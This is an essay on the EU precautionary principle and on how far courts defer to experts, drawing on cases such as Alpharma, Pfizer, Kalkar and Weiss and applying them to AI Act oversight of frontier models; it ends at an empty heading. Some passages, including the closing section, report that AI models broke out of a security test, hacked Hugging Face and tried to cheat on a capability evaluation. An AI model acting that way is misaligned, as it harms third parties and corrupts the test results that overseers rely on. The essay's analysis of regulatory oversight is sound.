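Farmers in the EU once added small doses of antibiotics to animal feed to make chickens, pigs and calves grow faster on less food. Doctors also used one of these antibiotics, bacitracin zinc, mainly on infected skin, and scientists were considering it for dangerous hospital infections resistant to another antibiotic, vancomycin. Experts feared that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to bacitracin zinc and that the resistance would spread to people, making the drug useless. Both sides in the later court case accepted that nobody had yet established that this happened with bacitracin zinc.

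Sweden banned antibiotics in animal feed in 1986. After joining the EU it could keep its ban only until the end of 1998, so it asked the EU to stop allowing them. Yet Sweden's own report found too little information to assess the risks of one of them, bacitracin zinc. A scientific working group planned to report on antibiotic resistance in mid-1999, and the first results of a monitoring programme were expected in 2000. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, did not wait for either, and in December 1998 it banned bacitracin zinc and three other antibiotics from feed because doctors also used them or might need them.

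Alpharma, the only company that made bacitracin zinc in the European Economic Area, asked the Court of First Instance, the EU's lower court, to annul the ban. It lost, as did Pfizer in a parallel case on the same day. The judgment, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), is still useful because it explains in detail when authorities may rely on the precautionary principle.

### How much evidence is enough

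The court did not require the Council to prove that bacitracin zinc had harmed anyone or would do so. But it held that authorities cannot act on a "purely hypothetical" risk that rests on "mere conjecture". No one can prove that a product carries no risk, so an authority that could act on conjecture could ban anything. The data available at the time must adequately support the conclusion that the risk exists, even if they do not prove it.

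Competent, independent experts who are open about their work must also assess the risk before the authority acts. Their assessment must be as thorough as the circumstances allow, but the court accepted that an authority may have to act before a complete assessment, which can take years, is finished. The court excused the lack of an opinion on the antibiotic bacitracin zinc from the EU's committee on animal nutrition, which it called exceptional, and relied instead on the committee's opinions on other antibiotics and on reports by international and national bodies.

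Most of the evidence was indirect. Experiments with other antibiotics had improved scientists' understanding of how resistance moves from animals to people. The Council also noted that chickens fed bacitracin zinc carried a higher share of resistant bacteria than other chickens. The court thought the Council could reasonably infer a risk from this evidence, although no study had traced resistance from bacitracin zinc in feed to a patient.

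Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, distinguishes two stages in this reasoning. Experts first establish what they can about the risk, and political institutions then decide whether society should accept it. Segnana agrees with the court that scientists should not make that decision, because voters cannot hold them to account. Under the Code, by contrast, the developer both assesses the risk and writes the criteria for accepting it.

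A German case illustrates a purely hypothetical risk. A woman feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The German Constitutional Court (2010) found her complaint inadmissible because she had not substantiated it. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reports that she could not coherently explain what would cause the catastrophe, and that scientists overwhelmingly considered the experiments safe. The court was applying German rules on constitutional complaints, not the EU's precautionary principle, but the case illustrates the same point, that even the largest imaginable harm does not justify a measure if nobody can explain how it would happen.

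Article 93 sets a similar threshold by requiring the Commission to have a "serious and substantiated concern" before it can request new safeguards. No court has yet interpreted this phrase. If the judges follow *Alpharma*, the Commission will not have to show that a model has caused an epidemic, but it will need more than a hypothetical scenario in which a model could cause one.

### Why the milder alternatives failed

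Alpharma argued that milder measures would have been enough, and that the EU could first have stopped pharmacies from selling antibiotics without a prescription, since experts broadly agreed that overuse in human medicine was the main cause of resistance. The court replied that the risks from medicine and feed were separate and added to each other, so reducing one was no substitute for reducing the other. An AI developer would probably get the same answer if it argued that governments should control laboratory supplies before asking it to improve its virus filter. The developer would have a better case if controls on supplies made its filter pointless.

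Alpharma also proposed phasing out the antibiotic. The court rejected this because resistance is "virtually irreversible" and disappears, if at all, only long after farmers stop using a drug. A slower measure would therefore not have protected people as well. Alpharma had not shown otherwise, so the uncertainty counted against the company.

Alpharma asked for bacitracin zinc to stay authorised for another 6 to 12 months while research continued. Farmers had used the drug for 40 years, and a British expert committee concluded in 1999 that there was too little information to justify banning it immediately. The court still let the Council ban it. It gave weight to the seriousness of antibiotic resistance and to farmers' ability to manage without the drug, though perhaps at a higher cost. Farmers could also keep using four antibiotics that the Council had not banned.

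The judges considered all these arguments under the same lenient standard as in *Fedesa*. The judgment therefore shows that the Council was allowed to ban bacitracin zinc, but not that it had to or that a better-informed authority would have made the same choice.

### Keeping a provisional measure provisional

The Commission had to re-examine the ban before the end of 2000, using the results of research then under way, and the court counted this requirement in the ban's favour. In most member states, farmers also had six months to use up their stocks.

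The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) turned such duties into general guidelines. An authority should keep a precautionary measure only while the science remains inconclusive and the risk is still too high for society to accept. The measure therefore ends when knowledge improves rather than on a fixed date, and someone has to do the research that could end it. The Commission added, when discussing a similar rule in world trade law, that authorities should not be able to use tight budgets to excuse long delays. If the same standard applied to the AI Office, which began enforcement with 36 people in its evaluation unit, it would have difficulty justifying long delays by a lack of resources.

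If the Commission restricted a frontier model, it could apply these guidelines by stating which test results would lead it to lift the restriction, so that the developer would know what to work on. A review after two years, as for the antibiotics, would be far too slow for AI. Anthropic went from restricting a model to releasing one of the same class, with filters, in about two months.

The guidelines also say that precaution does not always mean a ban, and that an authority may instead fund research, warn the public or do nothing. It should look for less restrictive measures that give equivalent protection, and treat comparable products alike. But the European Commission accepts that a ban may sometimes be the only possible response, particularly when gaps in the science leave few other options.

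Under the guidelines, the burden of proof depends on the type of product. A company needs approval before selling a medicine or pesticide in the EU, so it has to show that the product is safe. For most other products, consumers or authorities have to show the danger. An authority that acts on the precautionary principle may shift this burden to the producer, but only case by case, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*. Frontier models fall in between, because developers need no approval before release but have to assess the risks themselves.

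### The Kalkar reactor

*Alpharma* explains when an authority may take precautions. Germany's *Kalkar* judgment covers how much protection the law can require from a company whose technology nobody fully understands.

In December 1972, the authorities granted the first partial construction permit for the fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued to stop it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the operator had to take every precaution necessary "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". An appeal court doubted that such open wording was enough for a technology with such serious consequences, and asked the Constitutional Court whether parliament should have set more concrete criteria.

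The German Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) upheld the Atomic Energy Act. The judges compared three standards that a legislature can use. The first, "generally recognized technical rules", requires an authority only to find out what most engineers accept, but it lags behind new developments. The "state of the art" does not depend on general acceptance, so it keeps up better but is harder to establish. "Existing scientific knowledge" ties the required protection to the latest research. The court thought rigid limits would have made people less safe, because the authorities could not have tightened them as knowledge grew.

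The Code uses a similar scale. It defines best practice as what developers accept as the best way to deal with systemic risks, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Because the Code's "state of the art" includes research, it is closer to the strictest German standard than to the German standard of the same name.

The German court also held that the acceptable probability of an accident must fall as its possible consequences become more serious. By the same reasoning, an AI developer needs stronger evidence that its safety measures will prevent an epidemic than that they will prevent a wave of credit card fraud. But the operator did not have to rule out an accident with certainty, because the court held that citizens must bear risks that lie beyond the limits of practical reason. Lawrence (1989) discusses these as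 socially adequate residual risks in *Grundrechtsschutz, technischer Wandel und Generationenverantwortung*.

Which dangers count as beyond practical reason changes as people learn more. The court required the state to re-examine its policy if new developments called it into question. A few years ago, a regulator might have dismissed the idea that a model would break out of a security test and hack another company. OpenAI acknowledged in July 2026 that its models had done this, so developers can no longer treat it as a danger beyond practical reason.

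A weakness of applying the Kalkar standard to AI is that it gives companies a reason not to look for new dangers, since they have to guard only against those that science already recognises. This matters because frontier developers know more about their own models than anyone outside. The Code partly addresses the problem by requiring open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour as well as known dangers.

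### Evidence without a catastrophe

No frontier model is known to have caused an epidemic, but that record is weak evidence about the chance of a rare event. A regulator relying only on the accident record would need about 3,000 years without an accident to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a yearly chance above 1 in 1,000. Forty years without an accident, which is how long farmers had used the antibiotic bacitracin zinc, would only rule out yearly chances above about 7 percent. Both figures assume a constant risk, but the abilities of AI models change every few months.

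Regulators therefore have to rely on evidence about the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. Suppose that a model gives correct instructions for making a pathogen, that novices who use it do much better in the laboratory, and that testers can get past its filter with a few days' work. There is then evidence for each step from a request to an outbreak, although no one has observed the whole sequence. This resembles the evidence in *Alpharma*. If the argument instead depends on the model inventing a kind of weapon that no biologist can describe, it is closer to the black hole example.

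Capability tests can underestimate what a model can do if testers give up too early, and the Code requires developers to make serious efforts to bring out its full abilities. Tests can also exaggerate the danger, because an exam question about virology leaves out the contaminated samples and broken equipment that cause real amateurs to fail. Developers can draw on results from similar models, as the Council drew on research into other antibiotics. But the mechanism of resistance was broadly the same across those antibiotics, whereas two AI models with similar scores may behave differently under attack.

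A court would judge the decision by the information that the authority had, or should have had, when it acted. If the Commission restricted a model on good evidence and later research showed the model to be harmless, the original decision would still have been lawful, although the Commission would have to lift the restriction. An authority that ignored a study it already had could not defend its decision in this way.

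### The safety margin

Recital 7 of the Code refers to the precautionary principle, particularly for systemic risks that cannot yet be fully assessed with the available data. Under the recital, developers should therefore consider how quickly models are being adopted and the technology is advancing when they identify risks. The safety margin in Measure 4.1 has more effect on decisions. Developers must leave room for error when they check a model against their risk acceptance criteria.

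According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's website, the margin must account for three kinds of uncertainty. The source of the risk may change, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong because testers did not bring out the model's full abilities. Someone may also circumvent or disable the safeguards.

Suppose a developer's criteria require its strictest safeguards once a model can guide a novice through 80 percent of the steps for making a known pathogen. In testing, the model scores 70 percent. Without a margin for error, the developer could release it with lighter safeguards. But if users are likely to add tools that raise the score by 5 points, and earlier tests of this kind came out 10 points too low, the true figure could be 85 percent. A developer with an adequate margin would apply the strictest safeguards now.

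The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" for the risk. The Kalkar judgment suggests that it should grow with the severity of the possible harm. The margin could also depend on how uncertain the data are, like the safety factor toxicologists apply when they set an acceptable daily intake for a chemical. The Code also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which the AI Office can check. If outside testers repeatedly find that a company's models can do more than the company reported, its margin has been too small.

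A margin can also be too large without anyone noticing. The Commission's guidelines distinguish the caution scientists build into their estimates from the precaution decision-makers apply afterwards. If testers assume an unusually skilled attacker, analysts take the worst figure for the number of attackers, and managers then add a margin, they count the same concern several times. Multiplying three estimates that are each ten times too high overstates the risk a thousandfold. The AI Office should therefore ask the developer for its best estimate, the plausible range and, separately, the margin.

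### Deciding when the estimate spans a factor of 100

The Code allows developers to express a risk as a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros. For example, if experts put the chance that criminals will use a model for a major cyberattack at between 1 and 10 percent a year, and the damage at between €100 million and €1 billion, the average yearly damage is between €1 million and €100 million. Each estimate is uncertain by a factor of 10, so the result is uncertain by a factor of 100.

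The developer could block a jailbreak that is already public, vet everyone who wants advanced help with hacking, add a second filter nearly identical to the first, or withdraw the model. The table uses ALARP with a factor of ten, so the developer may refuse a measure only if it costs more than ten times its benefit. Blocking the jailbreak removes part of the original risk, and each of the other measures is considered separately as an addition to that block.

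| Measure | Share of remaining risk removed | Yearly cost | Cost divided by benefit at the low estimate | Cost divided by benefit at the high estimate | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the public jailbreak | 20 percent | €100,000 | 0.5 | 0.005 | Yes, across the whole range |
| Vet users | 50 percent | €20 million | 50 | 0.5 | Depends on the estimate |
| Add a near-copy of the filter | 1 percent | €16 million | 2,000 | 20 | No, across the whole range |
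| Withdraw the model | 100 percent | €4 billion | 5,000 | 50 | No, across the whole range |

Three of the four decisions are the same across the whole range of estimates. The developer has to block the jailbreak, can refuse the second filter and, under ALARP, can keep the model on the market. Only the decision on vetting depends on the estimate, and the regulator only needs to know whether the average yearly damage, before any of these measures, is at least €5 million. If it is, the developer has to introduce vetting. The experts therefore don't need to settle whether the damage is €30 million or €90 million, because vetting is required at both figures.

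The result also depends on how well vetting works, which the table treats as known. If vetting removed only 5 percent of the remaining risk instead of 50 percent, the threshold would rise from €5 million to €50 million.

A limit on acceptable risk can change the answer. Suppose the developer's own criteria allow average damage of at most €50 million a year. Once it has blocked the jailbreak, the remaining damage is between €0.8 million and €80 million a year, so the model might exceed the limit. Adding vetting lowers the range to between €0.4 million and €40 million, all of which is within the limit. The developer therefore needs vetting, or something equally effective, if it wants a safety margin that covers the top of the range, but not if it applies the limit to a middle estimate of €10 million.

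### When to wait for better information

The example also shows what research is worth. Suppose that the lowest and highest estimates are equally likely, and that the regulator counts a euro of cost the same as a euro of damage. Vetting would then either gain €20 million in a year or lose €19.6 million, so on average it would make almost no difference. A study that reliably showed which estimate was right would be worth nearly €10 million in the first year, because the developer could skip vetting if it would cost more than it saved. A study of the second filter would be worth nothing, since no plausible result would make that filter necessary.

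Waiting for a study is reasonable if the study will finish soon and could change the decision, and if waiting will not allow lasting damage. Alpharma's request to wait failed mainly because antibiotic resistance that developed during the extra months might never have gone away. The European Commission notes that when a risk is long-term, an authority can reduce the future harm only at the time of exposure.

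Whether an AI safety measure is necessary under uncertainty depends largely on how the developer distributes the model. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can release it to a few users, learn from their experience and tighten the safeguards later. Published weights cannot be taken back once better evidence is available. The same uncertainty can therefore justify withholding the weights while allowing access through a server.

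A restriction can also prevent people from gathering the evidence that would justify lifting it. Alpharma complained that the ban would spoil the monitoring programme it had helped to pay for, by leaving fewer animals on bacitracin zinc to study. The court replied that health could take priority over the research. That answer is harder to accept if the restriction is supposed to be provisional. Banning all use of a frontier model likewise prevents anyone from observing how people would misuse it. Giving a limited number of outside researchers access reduces this problem, though they are unlikely to use the model exactly as criminals would.

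### Can precaution forbid every option?

The best-known objection to the precautionary principle comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who developed it in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. He argues that if authorities must prevent anything that might cause serious harm, they cannot act at all, because restrictions carry risks too. Keeping a new medicine off the market protects patients from unknown side effects but may leave others to die of the disease it treats, so the principle forbids both approving and rejecting it. In his view, people who find clear guidance in the principle have noticed only some of the risks.

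Alpharma similarly argued that without bacitracin zinc, more chickens would develop a bowel disease, and vets would treat them with antibiotics that mattered more to human medicine. The court considered evidence from Sweden rather than assuming that precaution always favours a ban. Swedish farmers had serious problems with animal health for about three years after the 1986 ban, but they then improved hygiene, and the total use of antibiotics in farming fell. The judges acknowledged that Swedish farms are less crowded than Danish or Dutch ones, so the ban might work less well in those countries. But they found enough evidence for the Council to conclude that the ban would do more good than harm.

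The EU's version of the precautionary principle avoids Sunstein's paradox because it does not forbid every risky option. The Commission's guidelines require authorities to compare the likely short-term and long-term consequences of acting with those of not acting. But then precaution cannot settle a case by itself when both options carry risks, because the authority has to weigh them. The guidelines add only that health should count for more than money, which does not help when both options put lives at risk.

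A second reply is that an authority can usually lift a temporary restriction that turns out to be a mistake, but it cannot undo an epidemic. In *What Price Safety?*, Majone (2002) criticises precaution for lacking a sound logical basis and says it can distort regulators' priorities, but he still sees a legitimate role for it where irreversible damage is imminent. Sunstein accepts a narrower version of the precautionary principle for catastrophes. The argument is strong for open weights and for biological weapons. It is weaker where the restriction itself causes irreversible harm, for instance if a patient dies because a filter delayed research on a treatment.

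Restrictions on models that are good at hacking raise the same difficulty. They keep the models from criminals, but also from programmers who would use them to find and repair security flaws. The AI Office should require the same quality of evidence for a model's benefits as for its risks. If it disregards purely hypothetical attacks and accepts tests of how much a model helps attackers, it should also disregard purely hypothetical benefits, such as a cure for cancer, and accept tests of how much the model helps defenders.

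### Does the AI Act leave too much open?

Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the AI Act makes uncertainty a permanent part of the law instead of reducing it. On this view, "systemic risk" stands for our ignorance of what the most capable models will do, rather than for a measured danger. The Act's criteria also depend on existing technology, since a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Such a criterion identifies the leading models but not what is dangerous about them.

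Carey compares the computing threshold for systemic risk with EU fishing rules. The EU regulated the mesh of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, because scientists thought this would protect stocks. Experts later questioned whether it was wise to catch the large fish, which were most likely to produce large offspring. The EU had written into law a scientific assumption that later changed. Carey expects similar problems with the threshold, since a model below 10^25 operations can be dangerous in the wrong place and a model above it can be harmless.

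Carey also worries that the open wording leaves developers to decide what systemic risk means, and that they will concentrate on risks they can measure. Carey was writing about drafts of the Code, but the final version partly supports this concern. It lists fundamental rights among the five types of risk that developers must consider, but none of the four risks that always need attention is specifically about those rights.

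The Kalkar judgment offers an answer to the first part of this criticism. The German judges also faced undefined terms, and they accepted some legal uncertainty because fixed rules would have become outdated and left people less safe. The meaning of an open term can change as the science does, which was not possible with the mesh rule. The disagreement is about how precise the law should be, since Carey does not ask for AI to go unregulated either.

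The Kalkar judgment answers the concern about developers less well. In Germany, public authorities decided what the open terms required of the reactor, and courts could review their decisions. In *Alpharma*, ministers chose how much risk to accept. The Code lets the company choose first, including the size of its own safety margin. The AI Office can challenge that choice, but if it never does, developers will decide what "appropriate" means.

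## How far should regulators and courts defer to technical experts?

Deference means accepting another body's judgement, within limits, instead of deciding the question afresh. In a dispute over an AI developer's safeguards, it can happen at two points. The AI Office may accept the developer's conclusion that its virus filter is good enough. If the Commission instead demands a better filter and the developer goes to court, the judges may accept the Commission's conclusion that the old filter was too weak.

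People often argue that courts should defer to regulators, and regulators to developers, because whoever understands the technology best should decide. The argument is stronger for deferring to regulators, because developers have a financial stake in the decision.

### Why regulators have a better claim to deference than developers

Courts usually defer to regulators because regulators have expertise, answer to elected politicians and have to follow a fair procedure.

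Few judges have scientific training. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, a US appeals court, reviewed limits on lead in petrol. The judges acknowledged that they were not chemists, biologists or statisticians, and held the agency only to "minimal standards of rationality". They did not look for a single decisive study, because science rarely produces one.

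A frontier developer has even more expertise than the regulator, at least about its own model. But expertise makes a judgement reliable only if the expert is trying to get the answer right. A developer that finds its safety filter inadequate may have to delay a release and lose revenue. That incentive can bias its judgement even if its staff don't lie, because they choose which tests to run, when to stop looking for flaws and how to interpret an ambiguous result.

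Elected politicians also supervise the regulator. The European Commission decides how much risk the public should bear, and the European Parliament can force it to resign if it decides badly. In the *Pfizer* case of 2002, the EU's lower court ruled that even independent scientists may not make that decision. Segnana quotes the court's reason: "Scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority." A company's own scientists have an even weaker claim to make it, because they answer to the company's managers.

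Public authorities and AI developers also have different procedural duties. A public authority has to examine the evidence on both sides, hear the people its decision would burden, and give reasons. A developer deciding to release a model has no general duty to hear the people who would suffer if the model's filter failed.

Mistakes in the developer's favour are also harder to correct. A developer can sue if the Commission demands too much, but it has no reason to complain if the AI Office accepts a weak filter, and there may be no formal decision for anyone else to challenge. Even if there is one, EU law normally lets private outsiders sue only when a decision affects them directly and individually. A member state can sue more easily, as Sweden did over paraquat. Most cases in which regulators defer too much to a developer would therefore never reach a court.

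If the AI Office accepts the developer's figures without checking them, and a court then defers to the Office's expert assessment, only the developer has examined the filter.

### What EU courts check

EU courts review complex technical assessments for manifest error, overturning them only if they are plainly wrong. A challenger normally has to show that the authority's assessment is implausible, not just offer an equally plausible alternative. If the AI Office found that a filter misses 5 in every 100 dangerous requests and the developer's expert thought it misses 3, the judges would not choose between the two figures. But if the AI Office had tested last year's version of the filter by mistake, the developer could win without any scientific argument.

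EU courts make up for this light review of the substance by being stricter about how the authority reached its decision. The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991). A university in Munich had imported a Japanese electron microscope for research in chemistry, biology and geology. Scientific instruments were exempt from customs duty unless a European manufacturer made one of equivalent scientific value. The Commission decided that a Philips microscope was equivalent, so German customs demanded more than 31,000 marks in duty.

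The German court that heard the university's case doubted whether judges should keep reviewing such decisions only for manifest error. The European Court of Justice agreed that the Commission needed room for judgement on technical questions. But it held that procedural rights matter even more when an authority has this room. The authority must examine every relevant aspect of the case carefully and impartially, let the person affected state their views, and give adequate reasons.

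The Commission had failed on all of these points. It admitted that it always followed its group of experts, because it had no other source of information about the instruments. But nothing showed that the experts knew enough about chemistry, biology or geology, or that they had asked anyone who did. The university could not comment on the evidence the experts considered, although it knew best what its research required. The Commission had also copied its reasons from an earlier decision. The judges therefore declared the later decision invalid, without deciding whether the Philips microscope was equivalent.

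The judgment is also a useful guide to how the AI Office should deal with developers. Like the university, a developer knows its own technology best and has a financial interest in the outcome. The court held that the authority must hear such a party and use its information, but it did not let the university decide for itself whether it owed the duty.

Courts also check the quality of the evidence. The Commission had vetoed a merger between Tetra Laval, the world leader in drinks cartons, and Sidel, a French maker of equipment for plastic bottles. It predicted that Tetra Laval would use its strength in cartons to dominate the neighbouring market. The EU's lower court annulled the veto, and the Commission appealed, arguing that the judges should have deferred more. Agence Europe (2005) reports that the Commission lost the appeal because the lower court had properly explained why the evidence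 was insufficient and inconsistent. According to a summary on the legal website Mondaq, the higher court accepted that the Commission has a margin of discretion in economic matters, but said judges can still check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it considered all the information it needed.

*Tetra Laval* is a useful precedent for AI because the Commission had to predict what a company would do after a merger, through a long chain of causes and effects. A claim that criminals will use a model to attack hospitals depends on a similar chain. Under *Tetra Laval*, the Commission could make such a prediction, but it would need good enough evidence to support each step.

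### When the regulator disagrees with its own scientists

The *Pfizer* judgment, the companion to *Alpharma*, explains what authorities must do when they disagree with their own advisers. Pfizer was the world's only producer of virginiamycin, one of the other antibiotics in the EU's 1998 ban. Denmark had already banned it from feed to protect a class of related drugs that doctors might one day need. Danish doctors did not yet use these drugs, so the Danish laboratory that raised the alarm acknowledged that there was no acute threat.

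The Commission consulted the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition. In July 1998 the committee concluded that there was no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. A week later Denmark submitted a study on live rats, but the committee said it added nothing new. The Council banned the antibiotic throughout the EU anyway.

Pfizer argued that the Council could not override its own expert committee. The court disagreed, because the committee only advises and the political institutions decide. But an institution that rejects an expert opinion must give specific reasons, and Segnana reports that those reasons must be of a scientific level "at least commensurate" with the opinion. The Council met this standard partly by drawing a different conclusion from the committee's own analysis.

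The court was also strict about who counts as an independent expert. The Council argued that a standing committee had examined the rat study, but the judges did not accept this as scientific advice because the committee was not independent and did not publish its analysis. They excused the lack of a proper opinion on the study only because the institutions already had so much other information.

The same rule would apply if the Commission wanted to restrict a model that the Scientific Panel considered safe. It could do so, but only if its own scientists could show where the panel's reasoning failed. A stated preference for caution would not be enough. The rule applies differently when the Commission rejects a developer's safety report. The Commission must still answer the developer's main arguments, but the report does not warrant the special weight given to an independent committee, because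 the developer is assessing itself.

Under the *Pfizer* test, judges can tell whether an authority has engaged with contrary evidence and whether its conclusion follows from its reasons, but they do not decide which scientists are right. An authority can therefore follow the procedure and still reach the wrong conclusion.

### Two courts and one bond programme

The best-known dispute about light review concerns monetary policy. In March 2015 the European Central Bank (ECB) adopted a programme of buying government bonds to bring inflation back up to just under 2 percent. By May 2017 the programme had reached about €1.5 trillion. Several groups of Germans complained to Germany's Constitutional Court that the ECB was making economic policy, which the EU treaties leave mostly to the member states. The German judges asked the EU's highest court whether the programme was valid.

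The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the ECB's government bond-buying programme in the *Weiss* judgment. According to the court's *The ECB’s PSPP programme for the purchase of government bonds* (2018), it found no manifest error in the ECB's analysis that the purchases would help to raise inflation. It also found that the programme did not manifestly go beyond what was necessary. Interest rates were already as low as they could go, the ECB was already buying private assets, and a smaller or shorter programme did not seem likely to work as well or as quickly. The court was also satisfied that the ECB had weighed the interests involved, particularly the risk of losses for the national central banks.

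Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow this ruling in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020* (2020), concluding that the EU court's reasoning made the review of proportionality meaningless. The judges objected most to the balancing step. The EU court had considered possible losses on the bonds, but not the programme's effects on savers, pensions, house prices or companies that cheap credit was keeping in business. The German judges argued that this approach would let the ECB choose any method it considered suitable, even if the benefits were slight and the side effects severe.

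The German judges also objected to the word "manifest", which the EU court had attached to every step of its review. The Federal Constitutional Court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020) argues that such light review lets the ECB gradually extend its own powers. Either broad discretion or light review might be acceptable without the other, but the ECB had both.

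The German court found that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed the advantages of the bond purchases against their side effects, and that without documents no court could check whether it had. The court did not find that the purchases themselves were disproportionate. It ordered the German central bank to stop taking part after three months unless the ECB supplied a reasoned assessment by then.

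*Is the BVerfG PSPP decision "simply not comprehensible"?* (Marzal, 2020), a reply written within days of the judgment, defends the EU court. Marzal points out that the court often leaves out the balancing step, for national measures as well as European ones, so *Weiss* was not unusual. Courts have good reasons for this restraint, because they are badly placed to compare things as different as environmental protection and free trade. Marzal also accuses the German judges of weighing selectively, by listing the programme's drawbacks for savers and for budgetary discipline while ignoring its economic benefits and other concerns such as the environment.

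As this criticism shows, a court that reviews decisions more closely can steer the result without openly deciding the case, by deciding which effects the authority should have considered. But the criticism does not rebut the German court's narrower complaint that the ECB had recorded too little for anyone to review. Judges can require the ECB to show that it weighed the effects without redoing the weighing themselves.

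After the ruling, the ECB discussed the costs and benefits of its purchases at a meeting in June 2020 and supplied documents, some of them classified, which members of the German parliament could read in a secure office. Parliament declared itself satisfied on 2 July. Some of the original complainants went back to court, arguing that the ECB's assessment was inadequate. The Federal Constitutional Court dismissed their applications and declined to decide whether the assessment met the legal standard in every respect (*Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution*, 2021). The Commission later began proceedings against Germany over the 2020 ruling. According to EU Law Live's *PSPP*, it closed them after the German government gave "very strong commitments" to respect the primacy of EU law.

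A frontier developer would bring its case to the EU courts, so it could expect the lighter approach of *Weiss*. But it would be in a better position than the critics of the bond programme, who were attacking a general policy. A recall is a decision against one company, and that company can rely on all the procedural rights in the Munich microscope case. If the Commission imposes a fine, the AI Act also lets the EU court cancel, reduce or increase it.

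### Law, facts and predictions in the United States

American courts draw a sharper line between an agency's reading of the law and its view of the facts. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended forty years of deference to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, so judges now have to decide for themselves what a statute means. A year later, in *Seven County*, the court told judges to defer heavily to agencies on technical matters, including what the law firm Fredrikson calls their "predictive and scientific judgments".

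*Seven County* concerned a planned 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. A federal board had approved the railway after studying its environmental effects, but a lower court objected that the study should have covered the upstream and downstream projects the railway would make possible. The Supreme Court reversed the lower court 8–0, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025) quotes the majority's view that the main principle of review in such cases "can be stated in a word: Deference."

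Lawyers disagree about how new the deference in *Seven County* is. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the court clarified the old standard, modified it or announced a new one. Glicksman (2025) is more critical, remarking in the subtitle of *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that sweeping deference suddenly became a "bedrock principle". How much a court can enforce also depends on the statute. The environmental law in *Seven County* requires agencies to study a project's consequences but not to reach a particular decision. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to reduce risks as well as study them, so a European court would have more to enforce.

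Two decisions from June 1983 show what an agency must do to deserve deference on its predictions. In *Baltimore Gas*, environmentalists challenged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's "zero release" assumption, which was that, for licensing purposes, no nuclear waste would escape from long-term storage. The agency had no working storage site to study, but its staff believed that engineers would find a way to isolate the waste. As the Environmental Law Reporter's *Baltimore Gas & Elec. Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983) notes, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the agency had not acted arbitrarily. The agency had discussed the uncertainty openly and had made pessimistic assumptions elsewhere in the same estimate, for example that all the volatile material in the fuel would escape before the site was sealed.

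In *State Farm*, decided less than three weeks later, the agency lost. The government had planned to require airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. The traffic safety agency dropped the plan because carmakers intended to install belts that people could easily detach, so the rule might save few lives. Insurance companies sued, and all nine justices agreed that the agency had acted arbitrarily because it had never considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags.

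*State Farm* is particularly relevant to under-protection, because the insurers complained that the agency had done too little. The court required the agency to consider airbags, a well-known safeguard, before giving up on protection altogether, though it did not say that airbags were worth their cost. The AI Office would make a similar mistake if it let the developer remove an old virus filter because it was too expensive to run, without asking about newer filters that cost a fraction as much.

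The American distinction between law and fact is also useful in Europe, where courts decide for themselves what EU law means. Judges should give no special weight to the Commission's view on whether the AI Act covers a model that has not yet reached the market, because that is a question of law. Whether a particular model could help a novice make a virus is a technical question, so they should interfere only if the Commission is plainly wrong. Some questions combine the two. A court would decide for itself what "serious and substantiated concern" means in Article 93, but would largely let the Commission judge whether the test results amounted to one.

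Courts may also become more demanding as regulators improve. Fisher, Pascual and Wagner (2015) found in *Rethinking Judicial Review of Expert Agencies* that American judges reviewed the science behind national air quality standards more rigorously over the years, as the environmental agency developed more rigorous methods of its own. Judges without scientific training could check the agency's decisions against its published methods. The AI Office could help courts in the same way by publishing how it tests filters and how it decides that a result is good enough.

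### What the AI Office can check for itself

The European Commission always followed its experts in the microscope case because it knew nothing about the instruments except what they told it. The EU's AI Office risks becoming just as dependent on developers for information.

The evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan's figure for July 2026, or roughly two to seven for each of the 5 to 15 companies that may fall under the heaviest duties. Thorough tests take a lot of time. Anthropic's outside testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version of one filter, about a year's work for one person. The AI Office therefore cannot repeat every important test, even though it has the legal power to demand documents and evaluate the models.

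The AI Office can get help from outside experts. The Code requires developers to let qualified independent evaluators test their models, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the developer has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The developer chooses these evaluators and usually pays them, so they have some reason not to disappoint it. The AI Office can also appoint its own experts when it evaluates a model, and the Act requires members of the Scientific Panel to be independent of AI companies. That independence is valuable but makes recruitment harder, because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them.

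Regulators need access to developers' test records and models as much as they need staff. According to Stan, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were trying to cheat on a test of their own abilities. If a model cheats successfully and nobody notices, the developer will report a false score in good faith. To find the error, the AI Office would need detailed records of what the model did during the test, or would have to run the test again, because the report alone would not reveal it.

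### How much do the experts agree?

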